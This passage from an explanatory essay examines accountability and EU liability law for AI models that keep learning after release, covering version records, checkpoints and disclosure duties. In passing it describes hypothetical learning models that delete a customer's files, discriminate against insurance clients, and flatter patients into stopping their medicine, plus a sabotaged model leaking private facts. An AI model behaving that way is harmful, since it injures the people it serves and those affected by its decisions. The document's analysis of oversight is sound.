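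Cursor's process already had some features of a change control plan, including a defined data source, a set of tests and a rule against releasing a model that got significantly worse. To meet the FDA's standard, the company would also have had to set its pass marks in advance, compare every checkpoint with the original, record failures and have an outside authority review the plan before the first update. Only that review would have to happen at human speed. Software could do most of the rest within a five-hour cycle, so the approach is more practical for a coding assistant than its slow start in medicine might suggest. It would be much harder to apply to a chatbot that gives advice on any subject, or to a million personal copies of a model that each learn something different.

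## Who can be held to account for a model that keeps changing

A change control plan specifies in advance which updates a developer may make. If an update harms someone anyway, that person has to find out which model caused the harm and who is responsible for it. This is already difficult with language models that don't learn from their users.

### Published tests and the models people use

For *The Model You Evaluated Is Not the Model Being Served*, a paper at the 2026 machine learning conference ICML, researchers examined the public documents of 13 providers. Seven develop models and six host them. The researchers looked for three things that would connect a published safety test to the model in use:

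- a version name for the exact model that the developer tested;
- an identifier for the version that answers each request, visible through the API (the interface through which other software uses the model);
- a clear account of which changes in behaviour lead to new tests, or limit what the old tests can still show.

No provider's public documents contained all three. In four small experiments, behaviour varied with the language of the request, the service hosting the model, and the date. The cause of these differences could not be identified, because nothing public tied the service to a specific tested model. Providers may keep better records internally, but a customer or an injured person can't consult them.

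*Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) found much the same in a separate sample of nine developers and seven hosts. Seven of the developers published numerical safety results. Only Anthropic named the version it had tested, but some of its figures were the highest from several internal versions. None of the nine gave outsiders a way to verify that they were using the tested model. A name can also stay the same while the model behind it changes. DeepSeek used the identifier "deepseek-chat" for ten documented releases in nineteen months.

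Facchini (2026), in *Auditing a Moving Target*, measured how this affects a fairness audit. In the audit, language models decided whether and how much to invest in start-ups whose founders differed only in gender, origin and university. Facchini audited four models in September 2025. A year later, their providers had retired two and withdrawn another from the service Facchini used to reach it. The fourth had kept its name and still favoured graduates of elite universities, but only about four-fifths as strongly, so the old audit overstated its current bias. New York City accepts a bias audit of a hiring tool as evidence for up to a year, whereas the providers promised between zero and six months' notice of changes. In both cases that Facchini could check, they gave less notice than they had promised.

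### What an investigator needs after a harm

Facchini describes accountability as a relationship in which someone must explain their conduct to a body that can question them, judge them and impose consequences. To explain what a model did, a company needs to know the model's exact state at the time and the data that shaped it. It also needs a way to reproduce the behaviour and a person who answers for the decision to release that version. A company that updates its model continuously may have none of these.

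| What an investigator needs | How continuous updates remove it | What restores it |
|---|---|---|
| The exact state of the model | New weights overwrite the old ones | Stored checkpoints, and a version identifier on every answer |
| The data that shaped it | Lessons from many users mix, and the developer may delete them | A log of the data behind each update |
| A way to reproduce the behaviour | The current model may no longer behave that way | The checkpoint, with its instructions, filters and settings |
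| A person who decided | Software releases new weights automatically | A named person who approves each update, or the rule for releasing them |

Suppose an agent that is updated every five hours, like Composer, deletes a customer's files on Monday, and the customer complains on Friday. By then the developer has released about 19 newer checkpoints. If it kept none of the old ones, it can only test a later version of the model that deleted the files.

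Stored checkpoints also make it easier to find the cause of a fault. If a developer discovers a fault after a year and has kept all 1,750 checkpoints, it can test the middle one to see whether the fault had already appeared. By repeatedly halving the remaining period, it can identify the update that introduced the fault in at most 11 tests, since $2^{11} = 2{,}048$. It can then retrain from the previous checkpoint without the suspicious data and see whether the fault disappears. This search is reliable only if the fault persisted once it appeared. If refusals eroded over hundreds of small updates, there may be no single update that caused the fault. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative similarly warns that the cause of a harm can be hard to identify, because it might be the original training, the later learning, or the interaction between them.

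Storage would not be a serious obstacle for one shared model. A model with a trillion weights of two bytes each needs 2 terabytes, so a year of checkpoints would need 3,500 terabytes. At an assumed price of $20 per terabyte per month, the archive would cost $70,000 a month, which is modest for a product with millions of users.

A checkpoint alone may not be enough to reproduce an answer. *the name is not the model*, a forum post, compares two routes to what was nominally the same model. On one route, about one refusal in ten cited a "STRICT REFUSAL" rule that did not appear in the logged instructions. This never happened on the other. The user couldn't tell whether the model had invented the rule or a hidden software layer had supplied it. The record therefore has to cover the system prompt, filters, settings and route as well as the weights.

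Replicate, a hosting company, already identifies each version of a model by a hash, a short code calculated from the version's contents. According to Abraham and Bucknall, an evaluator who records the hash can later check that the version in use is bit-for-bit identical to the one tested. They found no other provider that offers this, but Replicate's example makes it hard to argue that it is technically impossible.

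### An insurance tool that learns to discriminate

Good records can establish what happened without settling who should pay. Wilf-Townsend gives a hypothetical example. A developer takes effective precautions against racial discrimination in its model. A software company retrains the model for the insurance industry and sells it to an insurance agent. The tool keeps learning as the agent uses it and begins to discriminate illegally against clients, though no one intended it to.

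The agent could be held liable because the agent's use turned a fair model into an unfair one. But the agent didn't mean to do this and probably lacks the skill and data to notice it. The software company should have anticipated the problem, since it chose to adapt a general model to an industry with well-known risks of discrimination, but it can reply that the tool was fair when delivered. The developer knows most about how models change and built one that users could alter permanently, but its own precautions worked until other people changed the model.

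AI laboratories now usually have both the most expertise and the most control over their models, which makes them natural targets for regulation. Wilf-Townsend worries that learning from use would separate the two by giving more control to users, who know much less. It would also weaken rules about how laboratories develop models, because important changes would happen after development. Facchini describes a different mismatch, in which an organisation must answer for decisions made with a model that only its provider can change. Both are versions of what political theorists call the problem of many hands, the difficulty of identifying anyone who is responsible for an outcome when many people contribute to it.

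Records would make the insurance case easier to decide. Suppose 500 agents each have their own copy of the tool. An investigator could give every copy pairs of applications that are identical except for signs of the applicant's race, much as Facchini did with founders. If only one copy discriminates, that agent's use is the likely cause, but if 300 do, the more likely cause is the learning method or their shared retraining. The investigator would have to test checkpoints from the time of the disputed decisions, because the copies may have changed since then.

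The strongest case is probably against whichever company enabled learning without limiting what the tool could learn or testing it for discrimination afterwards. That company could have prevented the harm at a reasonable cost, while the agent could not. If a user instead trains a model to break the law intentionally, Wilf-Townsend thinks the user should bear some liability. But such users may be hard to catch or unable to pay, so it remains unclear how much the developer should owe.

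### Learned behaviour under the Product Liability Directive

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), usually called the Product Liability Directive, requires manufacturers to compensate people harmed by defective products even if the manufacturer was not careless. It replaces a 1985 law and treats software, including AI systems, as a product. It applies to products placed on the market or put into service from 9 December 2026.

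The insurance clients could not rely on the European Union's *Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024). Its recitals, the explanatory paragraphs before the articles, exclude claims based only on discrimination, financial loss or a breach of privacy. Other laws may still give the clients a claim. The Directive covers death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and damage to property or data, with exceptions for professional use. If CodeBot learned a bad habit and deleted files, a family could claim for lost photographs, but an employer could not claim for a lost database.

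For harms the Directive does cover, Article 7 requires courts to consider how a product's ability to keep learning affects its safety when they decide whether the product is defective. According to recital 32, a manufacturer remains liable for harm if it designs a product that can develop unexpected behaviour.

A manufacturer can normally escape liability by proving that the defect probably arose after the product went on sale. Article 11(2) removes this defence if software within the manufacturer's control caused the defect. Under Article 4, control includes the ability to supply updates, so a developer that runs CodeBot on its own servers keeps control for as long as it offers the service. Recital 50 mentions defects that arise later through machine-learning algorithms. The developer therefore couldn't avoid liability by showing that CodeBot was safe at launch and learned the harmful behaviour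 from its users.

Suppose a chatbot learns from user approval to encourage patients who want to stop taking their medicine, and one of them becomes seriously ill. The developer could still make at least two arguments. It could claim that the chatbot's advice is information, which the Directive does not treat as a product, though a court might answer that the defect was in the software that produced the advice. It could also try to prove that nobody could have discovered the defect, even with the most advanced scientific knowledge available while the product was under its control. The developer's own knowledge would not matter. This would be hard to argue for flattery, because researchers had published experiments on harmful flattery by 2024. The defence might work better for a fault that was as unexpected as OpenAI's goblins but dangerous. Countries may limit this defence for particular kinds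 of product.

Article 8 treats a company as a manufacturer if it substantially modifies another company's product outside the original manufacturer's control and then sells it. But a modification the developer authorised counts as within the developer's control. A software company that retrains a model with the developer's permission might therefore share liability with the developer, and an injured person could seek full compensation from either. Someone who only uses the tool probably wouldn't count as a manufacturer.

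### When does a learning model become a new product?

A claim under the Directive normally expires ten years after the product went on the market, or after 25 years if an injury is slow to appear. A substantial modification restarts the ten-year period, and recital 40 includes substantial modifications caused by an AI system's continuous learning. This rule works well if a product changes on an identifiable date. But CodeBot might change a little every day, and the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative points out that a model has no natural point at which it becomes a new version, whether after a million interactions or ten million.

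Where product safety law defines a substantial modification, that definition applies, so the EU AI Act's exception for planned changes would apply to high-risk systems. A broad plan could therefore prevent years of learning from restarting a product's ten-year liability period. During that period, the developer would still be liable for defects the product learned under the developer's control.

The same question affects products already on sale. In *Same Rules; Different Routes* (2026), Eversheds Sutherland expects the old and new laws to operate side by side for some time, with the 1985 law still covering older products. According to Mondaq's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive*, a later modification or update may bring an older product under the new law. If CodeBot went on sale in November 2026 and kept learning, lawyers could argue about which law applied to harm it caused in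 2028.

### Proving that the model was defective

The injured person must still prove the defect, the damage and the connection between them. Article 9 lets a court order the company to disclose relevant evidence once the claim is plausible. If the company refuses, the court presumes the product was defective. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the injured person only has to show that a defect, or its connection to the damage, is likely. The company can try to rebut these presumptions.

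But the disclosure rule covers only evidence that the company has. If CodeBot's developer overwrote Tuesday's weights on Wednesday, it has no checkpoint to disclose, and a court might not treat that as a refusal. Under recital 46, courts should presume a defect when a product lacks logging equipment that the law requires. The AI Act will require logging for high-risk systems, but the Digital Omnibus has postponed that duty, and a coding assistant may never count as high-risk. The Directive is therefore clearer about who must pay for learned behaviour than about how to prove that the model had learned it.

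### National laws

Countries must put the Directive into their own law by 9 December 2026. By June, only Hungary had done so, and ten others had published drafts. Germany published its act on 27 October. According to A&O Shearman's *New Product Liability Act Promulgated* (2026), German courts will also be able to order disclosure from third parties, such as suppliers and software providers. This could help a claimant obtain records from a hosting company that is not a defendant. An independent expert can examine source code or training data before the other side sees it, which should make it harder for companies to withhold everything by citing trade secrets.

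National law matters even more for harms outside the Directive. The European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive but withdrew it in 2025, as Ganado Advocates' *The EU's Approach To AI Liability* (2026) recounts. Italy has since gone further with a decree of September 2026. According to Mondaq's *Italy's Evolving AI Framework*, the decree lets anyone harmed by an AI system request evidence, and allows a court to presume that the system caused the harm unless the defendant proves otherwise. This might help the clients in Wilf-Townsend's example, though they would still have to establish illegal discrimination. Italy has also made it a crime to omit required safety measures or human oversight from high-risk AI when this endangers people. A criminal case would usually require identifying the person who approved an update, which a compensation claim does not.

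British product liability law does not yet treat software as a product. In October 2026, the Law Commission, which advises on legal reform, proposed that it should. Legal 500's *Your Software Is About To Become A “Product”* (2026) gives late 2027 as the expected date of the commission's final report. The government would then decide whether to legislate.

### A ban or a duty to keep records?

A ban on post-deployment learning would simplify an investigation by leaving fewer sets of weights to examine. But freezing the weights wouldn't show a customer which version answered a question, and the audit of 13 providers found that the public link between tests and products was already missing. For a shared model on a developer's own servers, the loss of accountability justifies requiring the developer to keep records, which would also improve accountability for frozen models.

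Facchini would require a version record for every response, which would complement the learning logs Barez proposes. Abraham and Bucknall propose three levels of duty. A large change in ability or refusals would require a full new evaluation, a smaller measurable drift would require updated documentation, and a change to a component such as a filter or system prompt would require disclosure within a fixed time. Their numerical thresholds are only illustrative, and they acknowledge that developers might tune their models to the chosen tests. Six of the nine developers in their sample restricted benchmarking or had terms that could discourage it, so Abraham and Bucknall also recommend legal protection for outsiders who test models in good faith and in the public interest.

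The main drawback of such records is the risk to users' privacy. A complete log of everything CodeBot learned from would contain private code, passwords pasted by mistake and perhaps conversations about health. Legal claims can arise for ten years or more, so a cautious company would have a reason to keep the whole log. But European data protection law still applies, and it often entitles people to have their data deleted.

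Keeping different records for different periods would reduce this conflict. A developer could keep checkpoints, test results and a short description of each update for ten years, but delete the conversations after 90 days. An investigator could still find the faulty update and reproduce the behaviour, though not see exactly what users had taught the model. Weights can also contain personal facts, so developers would have to protect old checkpoints as carefully as old conversations. In the experiment by Bakman and colleagues, a sabotaged model revealed private facts after a single training step.

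Personal copies are harder to deal with. If a million users each had a 100-megabyte set of personal weights and the developer saved every set daily, a year's archive would be 36,500 terabytes, about ten times the size of the shared model's. Privacy might be a bigger problem than cost, because inspecting a personal copy could reveal a lot about its owner. Wilf-Townsend warns that continuous monitoring of individual copies would raise serious privacy concerns. If the copy learns on the user's own computer, the developer may have no records at all.

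The argument for restricting learning is better in that situation, at least where the model helps make decisions about other people. An insurance agent may be willing to give up a reliable record for privacy, but the clients the tool rejects haven't agreed to that exchange. A regulator could require that such a tool's weights stay fixed unless its operator can preserve the version used for each decision. The agent could still have a personal copy that learns to write letters.
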